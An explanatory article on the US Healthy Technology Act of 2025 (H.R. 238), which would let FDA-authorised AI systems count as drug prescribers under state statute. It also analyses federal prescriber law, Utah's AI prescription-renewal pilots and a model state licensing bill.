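# The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, the US bill that would let AI prescribe drugs

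## What the bill says and where it stands

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238) would let an artificial intelligence (AI) system count as a prescriber of drugs under US federal law. The system would need both a state statute authorising it to prescribe the drug in question and permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates medicines and medical devices. Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced the bill in the House on 7 January 2025. It went to a committee the same day and was still there in late August 2026.

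### Prescriptions and who may write them

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would amend section 503(b) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, pharmacies may currently dispense certain drugs only on a prescription from a "practitioner licensed by law to administer the drug", according to a Congressional Research Service summary reproduced on the tracking site Congress Docket.

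Prescribing, dispensing and administering are separate acts. The prescriber chooses the drug and orders it. The pharmacist dispenses it by checking the order, preparing and labelling the medicine, and handing it over. Administering means getting the drug into the body, as a nurse does with an injection and most patients do themselves with a tablet. The federal phrase mixes these acts up a little because it identifies valid prescribers by their licence to administer drugs, though nobody proposes that software should give injections.

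The bill would cover both initial prescriptions and renewals without distinguishing between them, although they differ in how much the prescriber has to decide. To write an initial prescription for a patient with newly found high blood pressure, a doctor has to confirm the diagnosis, choose among several families of drugs, check the choice against the patient's kidney function and other medicines, and set a starting dose. Suppose the doctor chooses lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, and orders 90 tablets, one a day, with three refills. After 360 days the supply runs out and the pharmacist needs a new order, called a renewal. Whoever writes the renewal starts with an established diagnosis and drug, and mainly has to find out whether anything has changed, such as whether the patient's blood pressure is under control or whether the patient is now pregnant, since lisinopril can harm a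 fetus.

States and the federal government each regulate part of prescribing. State legislatures and professional boards decide who may practise as a physician, nurse practitioner or pharmacist, and how far each profession's power to prescribe extends. The FDA decides which drugs companies may sell and which need a prescription, and it reviews medical devices, including some software. It does not license doctors, who may lawfully prescribe an approved drug for a use the FDA never reviewed.

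An AI prescriber would do a clinician's work, which states regulate, but it would also be a product sold for medical use, which the FDA regulates. The bill therefore requires permission from both the state and the FDA.

### The operative sentence

The bill would only add one sentence to the law, as paragraph (6) of section 503(b). The full text is in AGORA's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws and proposals.

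- "In this subsection". The new meaning would apply inside section 503(b). Other laws that define a prescriber for their own purposes would keep their definitions.
- "includes artificial intelligence and machine learning technology". The word "includes" adds software to the existing class of practitioners and removes no human from it. The bill has no definition of either technology. According to Legisletter's *H.R. 238*, a bill tracker's guide to the text, the phrase does not reach all software or all automated tools, but where the edge lies is anyone's guess. A fixed checklist written in ordinary code might or might not qualify.
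- "authorized pursuant to a statute of the State involved". This is condition (A), and the important word is "statute", meaning a law that the legislature has passed. The Congressional Research Service's summary has the looser "state law". The clause goes on to require authority to prescribe "the drug involved", so a state could open some drugs to AI and keep others closed.
- "approved, cleared, or authorized under section 510(k), 513, 515, or 564". This is condition (B), and any one of the four routes would do.

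The four sections cover quite different kinds of review. Section 510(k) lets the FDA clear a device that is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Section 513 covers how the agency classifies devices by risk, and includes the De Novo route for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices. Section 515 covers premarket approval, the most demanding route, for the riskiest devices. Section 564 allows emergency use of products that have not gone through the normal process. "FDA authorisation" is a convenient shorthand for all of them.

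The bill joins the two conditions with "and", so a system would need both a state statute and FDA authorisation to qualify. Condition (A) ties the state's permission to a particular drug, while condition (B) contains no reference to any drug or to prescribing.

The official title of U.S. Congress' *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025) describes it as a bill to "clarify" that AI can qualify as a prescriber. The Congressional Research Service uses "establishes" instead, which fits better because the bill adds a new paragraph with new conditions rather than explaining what the law already means.

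Even if the bill passed, AI could not prescribe drugs in a state until the state legislature passed its own law and the FDA authorized a company's product. According to Legisletter, the bill contains no funding, penalties or deadlines for action.

### What the text leaves open

On 10 February 2025, about a month after the bill was introduced, ABC News carried *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025), an article from MedPage Today, a news service for clinicians. The article notes that the bill does not specify which drugs AI could prescribe, in which settings, or whether a physician would have to review the order. The bill's wording would cover both a mild skin cream and warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose depends on regular blood tests. It would apply in a pharmacy kiosk or an intensive care unit, whether a doctor reads and signs the order or no human sees it before the pharmacist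 does. On physician review, the American College of Physicians had already taken the position in June 2024 that AI should complement clinicians' decision-making and not supplant it.

The bill leaves some of the details it omits to the states and the FDA. H.R. 238 would let a state limit AI to renewing prescriptions for a short list of drugs, with a physician signing each renewal. The FDA authorises devices for stated uses. The omissions therefore look like a defect mainly to people who want a national minimum standard. Stephan Fihn, a physician and professor at the University of Washington who also helps edit *JAMA Network Open*, seems to be one of them. He told MedPage Today that "there would have to be huge sets of regulations that govern this".

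Liability is a fourth gap. If an AI system harms a patient by prescribing the wrong drug, the patient might have a claim against the developer, the clinic that used the system, or a supervising doctor. The bill has no rule for choosing among them and does not require the state or the FDA to supply one before prescribing starts. *This Bill Could Make It Legal for AI to Prescribe Medicine* (Stewart, 2025), a Medscape article that Schweikert's office reposted on its website, quotes Samuel Cho, a spine surgeon at Mount Sinai West in New York, calling responsibility "a big, big unanswered question".

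Fihn's main complaint was about the bill's breadth. Fihn said it "seems premature" because it appears to let AI actually prescribe drugs, from very low risk to very high. But Fihn did not oppose the idea of AI prescribing. Fihn thought regulators would probably set a very high bar at first, much as people hold self-driving cars to a higher standard than human drivers. Fihn also thought AI prescribing would come eventually and could be a good thing, provided that proper testing showed it worked.

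Adam Rodman, a hospital physician who directs AI programmes at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, also doubted the timing more than the principle. He told MedPage Today that the technology was not nearly where it needed to be for this kind of prescribing. He saw the bill as a sign of enthusiasm, possibly aimed at the "huge care gaps" that arise when people struggle to see a doctor. He said the proposal might have looked like science fiction five years earlier but no longer did.

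Both doctors were judging the technology as it stood in early 2025 from professional experience, not from a test of an AI prescriber. So was Ravi Parikh, an oncology researcher at Emory University, who told Stewart later that month that the bill referred to technology "that doesn't exist yet". Utah has since let an AI system handle prescription renewals, though doctors were still wary of the programme in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). In October 2026 the state approved three more pilots that could end with AI providing medication without human review, according to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (2026). The renewal programme doesn't prove that the system prescribes well, but it makes "doesn't exist yet" hard to maintain. These developments don't affect Fihn's point about breadth, which was about the bill's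 wording.

### The bill's record in Congress

The bill's operative wording dates from 2021. Schweikert introduced the *Healthy Technology Act of 2021* (H.R. 5467) on 30 September 2021 and the *Healthy Technology Act of 2023* (H.R. 206) on 9 January 2023. The operative sentence is identical in all three bills. The phrase "artificial intelligence and machine learning technology" therefore predates OpenAI's release of ChatGPT by more than a year, and Schweikert did not revise it afterwards to deal with chatbots.

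Both earlier bills went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and then to its Subcommittee on Health, where, Stewart reports, nothing further happened. When BioWorld's *New bill in US Congress would allow AI to write prescriptions* covered the 2023 version, Schweikert was its only backer in the House.

H.R. 238 has followed the same path. A Legisletter page last updated in April 2026 lists a single action, the referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee on the day of introduction. It shows no floor debate and no cosponsors (members who formally sign on to a colleague's bill), so none of the committee's 54 members, 30 of them Republicans, had signed on. Schweikert, the sponsor, sits on the Ways and Means Committee and the Joint Economic Committee, so he has no vote on Energy and Commerce. A June 2026 copy of LegiPlex's *US Federal House Bill HB238* shows no matching bill in the Senate.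 In late August 2026, Modern Action, a site that helps people write to their representatives about bills, still listed the referral as the latest action.

Most bills in Congress die in committee, so dying there is weak evidence of a bill's prospects. This bill's lack of cosponsors is better evidence, because signing on takes a member almost no effort and even bills with no real prospects often collect a few names. McCarty (2025), in *Legislation would authorize AI to write prescriptions*, also inferred two months after the bill's introduction that the lack of cosponsors suggested it was "not ready for prime time just yet".

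In June 2026 Schweikert tried another route, an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill. Members often attach measures to this bill because Congress passes it nearly every year. U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (2026) would have applied to military hospitals and clinics and to TRICARE, the health programme for service members, retirees and their families. Under the military pharmacy benefit, a prescription from a qualifying AI system would have counted as if a licensed health care provider had written it.

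The amendment had the same two conditions as H.R. 238, with one addition. For patients outside the United States, where no state statute would naturally apply, the Secretary of Defense could have set up a process to take the statute's place. The amendment would also have applied "notwithstanding any law regarding the licensure of health care providers" who prescribe, an override that H.R. 238 lacks. But it would have left section 503(b) unchanged, so it would not have affected civilian patients outside the military system.

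The proposal does not seem to have reached a vote. In *H.R. 8800*, the House Republican Cloakroom's running list of floor amendments to the defence bill, Schweikert's name appears only beside No. 255, on using AI to audit the Pentagon's accounts. The House passed the defence bill that summer. The trade association ASA, in its bulletin *FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, expected the Senate to take up its own version in the autumn, with a vote on a compromise unlikely until after the midterm elections.

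H.R. 238 will lapse unless it becomes law before the two-year 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The 2021 bill lapsed when the 117th Congress ended on 3 January 2023, although Digital Policy Alert's *Algorithm design requirements in Healthy Technology Act* lists it as "rejected" on that date. The 2023 bill expired two years later, and Schweikert introduced H.R. 238 four days after that. A fourth version in the 120th Congress would need a new number, a new committee referral and a sponsor. The sponsor could be Schweikert, if he holds a seat in the new House, or a colleague willing to take over the text.

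## Who counts as a prescriber under federal law

The Healthy Technology Act would redefine a phrase that Congress wrote in 1951, "practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". Lawyers disagree about whether the phrase could already cover software. If it could, a state could let an AI prescribe without the bill.

### The prescription rule

Under section 503(b), which appears in full in the U.S. Code's *Exemptions and consideration for certain drugs, devices, and biological products*, a drug requires a prescription if it is too dangerous to take unsupervised or if the FDA has approved it only for use under a practitioner's "professional supervision". The danger may come from the drug's toxicity, the way patients use it, or the "collateral measures" its use requires, such as regular blood tests for warfarin. In both cases, the supervisor must be a practitioner licensed by law to administer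 the drug.

Pharmacists may dispense these drugs on a written prescription from such a practitioner, or on an oral one that they promptly write down and file. They may also refill a prescription if the prescriber authorised the refill. Dispensing a drug in any other way makes it "misbranded", even if the drug is genuine and its label is accurate.

The government can seize misbranded drugs, according to a federal appeals court opinion on Justia, a free archive of case law. It can also prosecute people who sell them. In *De Freese v. United States*, also on Justia, a jury convicted a doctor and a Mrs. DeFreese of selling amphetamine without a prescription, and the trial court sentenced them to a year on each count. The offence is dispensing the drug without a valid prescription, so a pharmacist who fills an invalid AI prescription risks prosecution even if the AI chose the right drug.

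The rule comes from the Durham-Humphrey Amendment, which became law on 26 October 1951 and is named after Representative Carl Durham and Senator Hubert Humphrey, both trained pharmacists. The original text, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 215* (1951), had a third category of prescription drug, for habit-forming medicines, and required the label warning "Caution: Federal law prohibits dispensing without prescription". Congress has since dropped that category and shortened the warning to "Rx only", but it has not changed the phrase "practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug".

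### How states fill in "licensed by law"

Section 503(b) does not define "practitioner" or list the professions that qualify. For ordinary drugs, "licensed by law" in practice means licensed by a state. Another provision of the same Act, in a copy hosted by TRAC, refers more explicitly to a "practitioner licensed by applicable State law".

In 1951 almost all prescribers were physicians or dentists. States began to let nurse practitioners prescribe in the 1970s, and every state now does, though many still require some arrangement with a physician. Many states also give pharmacists narrower powers to prescribe particular products, such as hormonal contraceptives.

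Congress did not have to rewrite the phrase in section 503(b) for either profession. Once a state let nurse practitioners prescribe lisinopril, a pharmacist there could fill their orders without breaking federal law. If the state withdrew that power, the same orders would also become invalid under federal law without any action by Congress.

### Whether a state could license an AI today

Supporters of state licensing can build on this history to argue that the bill is unnecessary:

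1. Federal law requires a prescription from a practitioner licensed by law.
2. States decide who gets a licence, and they have licensed new kinds of prescriber without asking Congress.
3. Nothing in section 503(b) limits "practitioner" to human beings.
4. A state can therefore license an AI to prescribe, and pharmacists can fill its orders.

*The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures from the Cicero Institute, a think tank, takes roughly this approach. It would create a new type of licensed health care provider, the "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider", which could order prescription drugs other than controlled substances. With the highest grade of licence, the provider's AI could prescribe without a human supervising each case. The paper cites nurse practitioners and physician assistants as precedents.

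The model bill would license the company or other legal entity that runs the AI. That could help with the federal question, because the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act's general definition of "person" includes corporations. Anyone who argues that a practitioner must be a person therefore still has to explain why that person must be human. But "practitioner" is a narrower word than "person", and many states forbid corporations to practise medicine, a ban the model bill has to waive for its new licensees.

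One clause of the model bill denies any authority for conduct that federal law expressly prohibits or that would put a licensee in unavoidable conflict with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. If "practitioner" means a human being, that clause could cancel much of the prescribing power the model bill grants.

Opponents can accept that states control licensing and still reject the claim that "practitioner" has no human limit. Their argument runs as follows:

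1. A state licence settles whether a practitioner is licensed, but not whether something is a practitioner in the first place.
2. What "practitioner" covers depends on what Congress enacted, which courts work out from the ordinary meaning of the words and the text around them.
3. In 1951 a medical practitioner was a human being with a profession. The surrounding text fits that meaning, with its references to oral prescriptions, "professional supervision" and the prescriber's name on the label.
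4. Software is therefore not a practitioner, whatever licence a state gives it.

Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, takes this side. She wrote about the issue in the *New England Journal of Medicine* with I. Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School and Ravi Parikh, the Emory researcher who had doubted in 2025 that the technology existed. In *Paper*, the University of Illinois News Bureau's summary of that article, Gerke says the plain text calls for "a licensed human physician, not an AI tool".

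Limiting the word "practitioner" to physicians is too narrow, since nurse practitioners already qualify. The argument that a practitioner must be human is harder to dismiss. The word presumably has some limit, because a state could not make a vending machine a practitioner by licensing it. Nobody had to ask what that limit was when states extended prescribing to nurses and pharmacists, because they were trained people, like the prescribers they joined.

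An AI that questions a patient and chooses a drug is much closer to a clinician than a vending machine is. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania argues in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) that a model able to interpret lab results, set doses and counsel patients sounds more like a human practitioner than a device. He and two co-authors had already raised the idea of licensing such systems in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025). But the resemblance is mainly a reason for legislators to create a licence, and is weaker evidence that Congress had already provided for one in 1951.

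Gerke's reading seems to fit the ordinary meaning of the words better, but the details of the text don't settle the matter. Software can phone in a prescription, and a label can carry a product's name. Courts also apply old statutes to inventions their drafters never imagined, and Congress left the choice of prescribers so completely to the states that a judge might leave this choice to them as well. Steinbrook (2026) calls the question unclear and expects that Congress or the courts may have to resolve it. Steinbrook wrote the column, *Outrage of the Month*, for Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants Utah to suspend its programme.

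### Why Utah has not settled the question

Utah's renewal programme is a poor test of whether states can license an AI, because Utah has not clearly licensed one. Doctronic, whose system has handled renewals there since January 2026, works under a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract that relaxes specified state rules for one company for a limited time. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes such agreements as adjusting how an existing rule applies to a specific product. According to the abstract of *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a Stanford paper, the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against the developer.

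A promise not to punish someone is different from a licence, so Doctronic's system might fail the federal test even if a state could license an AI by statute. Utah cannot waive federal law. Zach Boyd, the state's director of AI policy, accepted this in Payne's *Health Chatbot Disputes Spark Questions Of Oversight* (2026), saying the programme's legal flexibility "has no bearing on the applicability of federal laws". Steinbrook nevertheless implies that Utah's waiver keeps the drugs from being misbranded, and Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived the state and federal requirements that stood in the way.

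Doctronic may be able to argue that a human practitioner formally issues every prescription. Drug Topics (2026) reported that a Doctronic physician would stay listed as the prescriber even in the later phases, when the AI decides independently. But section 503(b) requires a prescription "of a practitioner", and a prosecutor could argue that an order the doctor never saw does not qualify. The acne programme that Utah approved in October 2026 avoids this problem for now because a doctor must review every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026).

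For now, the answer depends on the FDA, as Gerke says, because private citizens cannot bring enforcement cases under the Act. The agency has declined to comment on the programme, saying the issue lies outside its purview, and it has sometimes deferred to state frameworks, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The Associated Press reported that the FDA had signalled no plan to intervene. The agency's inaction protects Doctronic for now, but later leadership could take the opposite view, and since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

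### What turns on "clarify"

Whether "clarify" is the right word for the bill's title depends on what the law already allows. Gerke reads current law as barring AI from prescribing, so H.R. 238 would lift a ban. The argument for state licensing assumes that a state licence is enough today, in which case the bill would add a restriction by also requiring FDA authorisation.

If the bill passed, a state that had already licensed an AI without FDA authorisation might argue that the word "includes" in the new definition leaves room for other kinds of practitioner, including its own licensee. A court would probably reject this argument, because accepting it would make the bill's two conditions pointless. Advocates of state licensing therefore have some reason to oppose the bill.

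The word "clarify" in the bill's title could also matter for prescriptions that pharmacists filled before the bill took effect. A pharmacist facing prosecution over one of them could argue that Congress had merely confirmed what the law always meant. Courts sometimes accept this kind of argument, but they look at what an amendment does as well as what Congress calls it, and this one would add two conditions that section 503(b) does not contain. The word also appears only in the title, not in the sentence the bill would add to section 503(b), so it would give the pharmacist limited help.

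The legal picture is unsettled, but the pending bill is weak evidence of that. Bressman relies on the bill to infer that the picture is "at minimum, unsettled", yet it is one member's proposal and its committee never took it up, so it shows almost nothing about what an earlier Congress meant. For the same reason, the bill's failure would not show that AI prescribing is illegal.

### When software supplies the supervision

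The phrase that the bill would redefine also appears in the test for whether a drug needs a prescription. In AGORA's copy of the text, the new definition applies throughout the subsection, so H.R. 238 would change this test too. An AI that met both conditions could then provide the supervision required for drugs that are too dangerous to use without it. If it ordered a warfarin patient's blood tests, read the results and adjusted the dose, the patient would count as under a practitioner's supervision even with no human clinician involved.

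Counting software as a practitioner could mean that more drugs need a prescription, even though software can supervise anyone with a phone. Suppose a company shows that patients can safely take a cholesterol drug if an app screens them first, with no clinician involved. Today, if the app is not a practitioner, the company can argue that the drug is safe without a practitioner's supervision and that the FDA should let shops sell it over the counter. If the app were a practitioner, the same evidence would show that the drug is safe only under a practitioner's supervision, so it would need a prescription.

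The bill would probably have little effect on which drugs require a prescription. The FDA decides that for the whole country, while an AI would count as a practitioner only where a state statute authorised it to prescribe the drug in question. The agency could hardly apply a test that gave different results in different states, so it would probably keep asking whether patients need a human clinician.

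### The laws the bill would leave alone

The new definition would apply only to section 503(b). Section 503(d), on free drug samples, refers to a "practitioner licensed to prescribe such drug", and the bill would not make an AI eligible to receive samples. The FDA's labelling rule, in eCFR's *Prescription drugs for human use*, uses a different phrase, "licensed by law to administer or prescribe".

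The Controlled Substances Act, which covers opioids, stimulants, and many sleeping pills and anti-anxiety drugs, matters much more. Anyone who prescribes these drugs generally needs both state authority and a registration from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). DEA regulations also require the prescription to come from an "individual practitioner", meaning a physician, dentist, veterinarian or other individual with the necessary permission. H.R. 238 would not change these requirements. Section 503(b) already has a clause from 1951 that preserves separate federal requirements for narcotics and marijuana.

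Even projects that favour AI prescribing exclude these drugs. The Cicero Institute's model bill leaves them out, and Utah bars Legion Health, which runs the state's second pilot, from handling them, according to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*.

*Legislation* (2025), posted on the blog Discoveries in Health Policy a month after the bill's introduction, pointed out two obstacles to payment under Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Part D, which covers most drugs from pharmacies, requires the prescriber to have a National Provider Identifier, a federal number for health care providers. Part B, which covers many drugs that clinics give, generally requires the drug order to be incident to a physician's services. The bill would not give an AI an identifier or the status of a physician.

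Doctronic's current patients may not notice the problem. The company's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* states that the pharmacy receives a standard electronic prescription and that patients' insurance may cover the medicine. This presumably works because a physician is the listed prescriber. An AI prescribing in its own name, as the bill would allow, would not have that advantage.

States and the federal government jointly fund Medicaid, the insurance programme for people on low incomes. The Cicero Institute evidently doubted that federal money would be available for AI providers. Its model bill would give a provider without a federal identifier a state one, and would pay the provider's claims from non-federal funds until the federal Medicaid agency confirmed that it would contribute.

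State pharmacy law would also need attention. Most state pharmacy and medical practice acts assume that a licensed human writes the prescription, according to the law firm Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*. The firm asks how a pharmacist's duty to check that a prescription is proper applies when an AI made the decision, and whether a pharmacy in another state may fill the order. A legislature could authorise an AI to prescribe but fail to change the rules on whose prescriptions pharmacists may accept.

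### Two orders at one pharmacy

Suppose H.R. 238 has become law, and an AI sends a pharmacist two orders for a 70-year-old patient with Medicare drug coverage. One is for lisinopril, and the other is for zolpidem, a sleeping pill and controlled substance. The AI has FDA authorisation, and a state statute lets it prescribe both drugs.

The lisinopril order meets the requirements of section 503(b). The pharmacist still has to confirm that state pharmacy law accepts it and decide which prescriber's name to print on the label. If the AI has no National Provider Identifier, the order fails Medicare's requirement for Part D, and the plan can refuse to pay. The patient can still buy the tablets, and the refusal may not matter much because lisinopril is a cheap generic.

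The zolpidem order also meets the requirements of section 503(b), because the AI counts as a practitioner under that section. But the pharmacist must refuse the order because the AI has no DEA registration and is not an individual practitioner. Neither the state statute nor the FDA's decision can change that. The patient needs a prescription from a registered clinician.

If Congress never passes the bill, the pharmacist must still refuse the zolpidem. Dispensing the lisinopril is lawful if a state can license an AI, but if Gerke is right, the drug is misbranded. The pharmacist can't resolve that at the counter, so the safest course is to phone a doctor, who can give an oral prescription for the lisinopril that the pharmacist writes down.

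## What it means for a state to authorise an AI prescriber

Under condition (A) of H.R. 238, a pharmacist could fill an AI's order only if "a statute of the State involved" authorised the AI to prescribe "the drug involved". No state seems to have passed a statute that clearly does this. Utah lets companies test AI prescribing under temporary waivers. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa tried and failed in 2026 to create a licence for AI providers. Several other states have reserved some clinical decisions for humans.

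### Statute, state and drug

Agency rules, exemptions and decisions not to enforce a rule are not statutes. But agencies usually get the power to make them from a statute, and the bill's phrase "pursuant to" means roughly "under the authority of". A legislature would therefore not have to name a product. It could permit AI prescribing in general terms and let a board choose the systems, much as medical practice laws let physicians prescribe and leave boards to decide who becomes a physician.

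A state law that lets AI prescribe lisinopril clearly qualifies, but it is harder to say how general a statute can be and still qualify. A governor's order clearly isn't enough if no statute supports it. The bill's official title on GovInfo, the federal government's online document archive, is looser and refers only to AI "authorized by the State involved". Courts may use a title to help interpret an ambiguous text but not to override a clear one, so the word "statute" in the bill's text would still apply.

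H.R. 238 does not define "the State involved". Suppose a patient in Idaho uses an AI run by a company in Utah, and a pharmacy in Arizona mails the tablets. Idaho has the strongest claim, because states generally treat a remote consultation as happening where the patient is and require the doctor to be licensed there. Arizona also has a claim, because section 503(b) regulates dispensing, which happens at the pharmacy. Utah has the weakest claim. A cautious pharmacist would want the AI to be authorised in both Idaho and Arizona.

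The phrase "the drug involved" follows the wording of section 503(b), which already ties a practitioner's licence to "such drug". States set many prescribing powers by drug, so a pharmacist who may prescribe contraceptives usually can't prescribe warfarin. The same approach makes sense for AI because good performance with one drug is poor evidence of good performance with another. An AI that asks the right questions before renewing lisinopril may still be bad at adjusting warfarin doses from blood tests.

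Each of Utah's AI pilots already has a list of approved drugs, ranging from roughly 20 to roughly 200, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy. The state later removed flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative found in some headache tablets, from Doctronic's list. If H.R. 238 had been law and such a list had counted as state authorisation, removing flecainide would have ended the AI's power to prescribe it.

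A legislature could also be much less selective, since condition (A) does not require it to distinguish between drugs. A statute that let AI prescribe any drug except controlled substances would cover lisinopril without naming it.

### Utah's temporary waivers

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within the state's Department of Commerce in 2024. Utah's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), as amended in 2026, lets the office sign regulatory mitigation agreements, which allow a company to "use or deploy artificial intelligence technology despite a law or rule" that might otherwise hinder it.

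To qualify, the company must show that it has the expertise and money to run the test, a plan for monitoring the risks, and a product whose possible benefits to consumers may outweigh those risks. Both the office and the head of the agency that regulates the field must sign the agreement. For health care, that agency is usually the Division of Professional Licensing. An agreement lasts at most 12 months, with up to two 12-month extensions, and the office can end it at any time for any reason.

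The Act applies to every regulated industry and does not mention prescribing. Before Doctronic, the office had made agreements with ElizaChat, for a mental health app that schools can offer teenagers, and with Dentacor, for help diagnosing dental conditions, according to the National Law Review.

Doctronic and the state signed their agreement in October 2025. It's still headed "draft" in the copy the state published, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Its schedule of relief combines a permission with several promises:

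- Doctronic may use its AI to "authorize the renewal" of a Utah resident's verified prescription, and send it to a pharmacist licensed in Utah.
- The Division will not take action against Doctronic for unlawful conduct, a category that includes practising without a licence, as long as the company keeps to the agreement.
- The Division will not discipline a clinician whose only part in a renewal is to be the "named prescriber" and who has no direct contact with the patient.
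- The Division relaxes some of the state's telehealth rules for the AI.

The agreement covers only renewals of drugs on an attached list. It doesn't change federal law, privacy law or patients' right to sue. Other Utah agencies keep their powers, because only the Division gave any up. Limiting the agreement to Utah residents avoids most of the uncertainty about which state is involved, though it could still arise if a resident spends the winter in Arizona.

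The pilot's first 12 months ended in October 2026. The state has presumably extended it, because *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) described it that November as still running, with a licensed practitioner authorising every request.

### Whether Utah's agreement would satisfy the bill

Utah has a respectable argument that its AI pilot would count as authorised "pursuant to" a state statute. No statute names individual doctors. A legislature sets up a system of approval, an agency decides which doctors to approve, and those doctors then prescribe "pursuant to" the statute. Similarly, Utah's legislature set up a system for AI, two state bodies approved Doctronic under it, and the agreement permits the AI to authorise renewals of listed drugs. *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, seems to take a similar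 view, describing the pilot as enabling an AI system to "legally issue routine prescription refills".

The comparison with doctors fails because Utah's legislators have not chosen to let software prescribe. In a medical practice law, legislators have chosen to let physicians prescribe, and the agency decides only who is a physician. Utah's AI statute is not specific to prescribing and would apply in the same way to a program that appraised houses.

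The agreement also reads more like an exemption than a grant of authority, because it contains promises not to punish. In April 2026, the state rejected the medical board's request to suspend the pilot and described its own power as one to "temporarily waive specific regulatory requirements" (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

The state's public guidance is even less helpful to Doctronic. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, an agreement does not license AI companies to practise a regulated profession, and a licensed practitioner still issues each order. If the physician is the prescriber, the state has not authorised the AI to prescribe. Utah has good reasons to describe the pilot this way, since a human prescriber makes it easier to deal with pharmacies, insurers and current federal law. But it could hardly then argue that the AI is the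 prescriber to satisfy H.R. 238.

Timing is also a problem, because the definition that allows AI use "despite a law or rule" dates from 2026, after Doctronic signed. The earlier section, in Counsel Stack's *Regulatory mitigation agreements* (2026), let the office grant temporary "regulatory mitigation". According to the National Law Review, that term included restitution to users, time to fix violations, civil fines and other terms tailored to the technology. The earlier section is a weaker basis for a power to prescribe, although an extension granted under the new text might strengthen that basis.

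A court would probably find that the agreement fails condition (A). Almost every lawful act of a state agency has some basis in statute, so if a general law on AI testing were enough, the condition would mean little more than "authorised by the state", a phrase from the bill's title, not its text. Utah could reply that the word "statute" would still exclude orders with no legislative basis, but very few lawful orders lack one.

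Utah's acne programme comes closer to prescribing because it gives an AI system a path to issuing initial prescriptions, as the radio station WBAP reported. But it depends on the same general statute, and doctors still review every case. The 2026 amendments also created "joint interpretation agreements", in which the office and an agency clarify how an existing law applies to AI. Such an agreement might help if Utah's prescribing laws were ambiguous about software, but it could not authorise software to prescribe if those laws did not allow it.

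Failing condition (A) would not make the Utah pilots illegal, because Doctronic could keep relying on its named physician, though the current legal doubts about that arrangement would remain. Utah could also meet the condition by passing a short law that lets the Division authorise AI systems to prescribe from a list of drugs. The AI office must report to a legislative committee every year and recommend legislation based on its findings, so it could propose this law then.

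### Licensing AI as a provider

The Cicero Institute's model bill would give the AI's operator a licence. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, founded the institute, which published the first of several versions of the bill, *The AI Medical Services Act*, in January 2026.

Each licence in that version has a class and a level of autonomy. Level L2 covers AI supervised by a clinician who can intervene, and L3 covers AI that acts alone. AI at either level may order any prescription drug within the licensee's approved scope, except controlled substances. New applicants get a provisional licence for up to two years, during which they report data to the state. They move to a full licence once the regulator finds they have met published safety benchmarks.

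Several terms favour approval. The regulator has 30 days to check that an application is complete and then 90 days to decide. If it misses the deadline, the company automatically gets a provisional licence by swearing that it meets the minimum requirements. That licence lasts 90 days or until the regulator decides, whichever comes first. A rule that materially restricts what licensed AI may do needs a two-thirds vote of the board, along with written findings that substantial evidence shows a risk to patients and that no milder rule would address that risk.

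The January version gave these powers to an independent board of 11 members, only one of whom had to be a physician. By August the Cicero Institute had cut the board to nine members, at least four of them clinicians, and made it advisory to the director of the state's licensing division. Version 2.1 followed on 25 September. According to Azra Bihorac's critical essay on the model bill, *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), the board can still block restrictions under this version because no rule narrowing an AI provider's scope can take effect unless two-thirds of the board's members approve it.

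A state that enacted the template would probably satisfy condition (A) for every drug the licence covered. Each licence covers particular AI services, so it seems to meet H.R. 238's requirement of authority for the "technology", even though a company holds the licence.

Condition (B), which requires FDA authorisation, would be a bigger obstacle. The template's Class A is for services that do not rely on FDA clearance or approval, and the August version describes clinical AI as a professional service "rather than a federally regulated commercial device". A Class A licensee with no FDA authorisation would meet H.R. 238's state condition but not its federal one. Class B, for AI that already has FDA authorisation, fits the bill's requirements much better. The two proposals share a goal, but the template is evidently meant to make FDA authorisation optional.

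Idaho's version of the template is the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 945* (2026), which the House Ways and Means Committee introduced on 25 March. The last action BillTrack50 lists is a House Business Committee meeting two days later. The bill also drew objections from opponents of regulation. Miller (2026), in *House Bill 945*, scored it at minus six for the Idaho Freedom Foundation, a free-market group, objecting to the new board, the fees, a surety bond of at least $50,000 and fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

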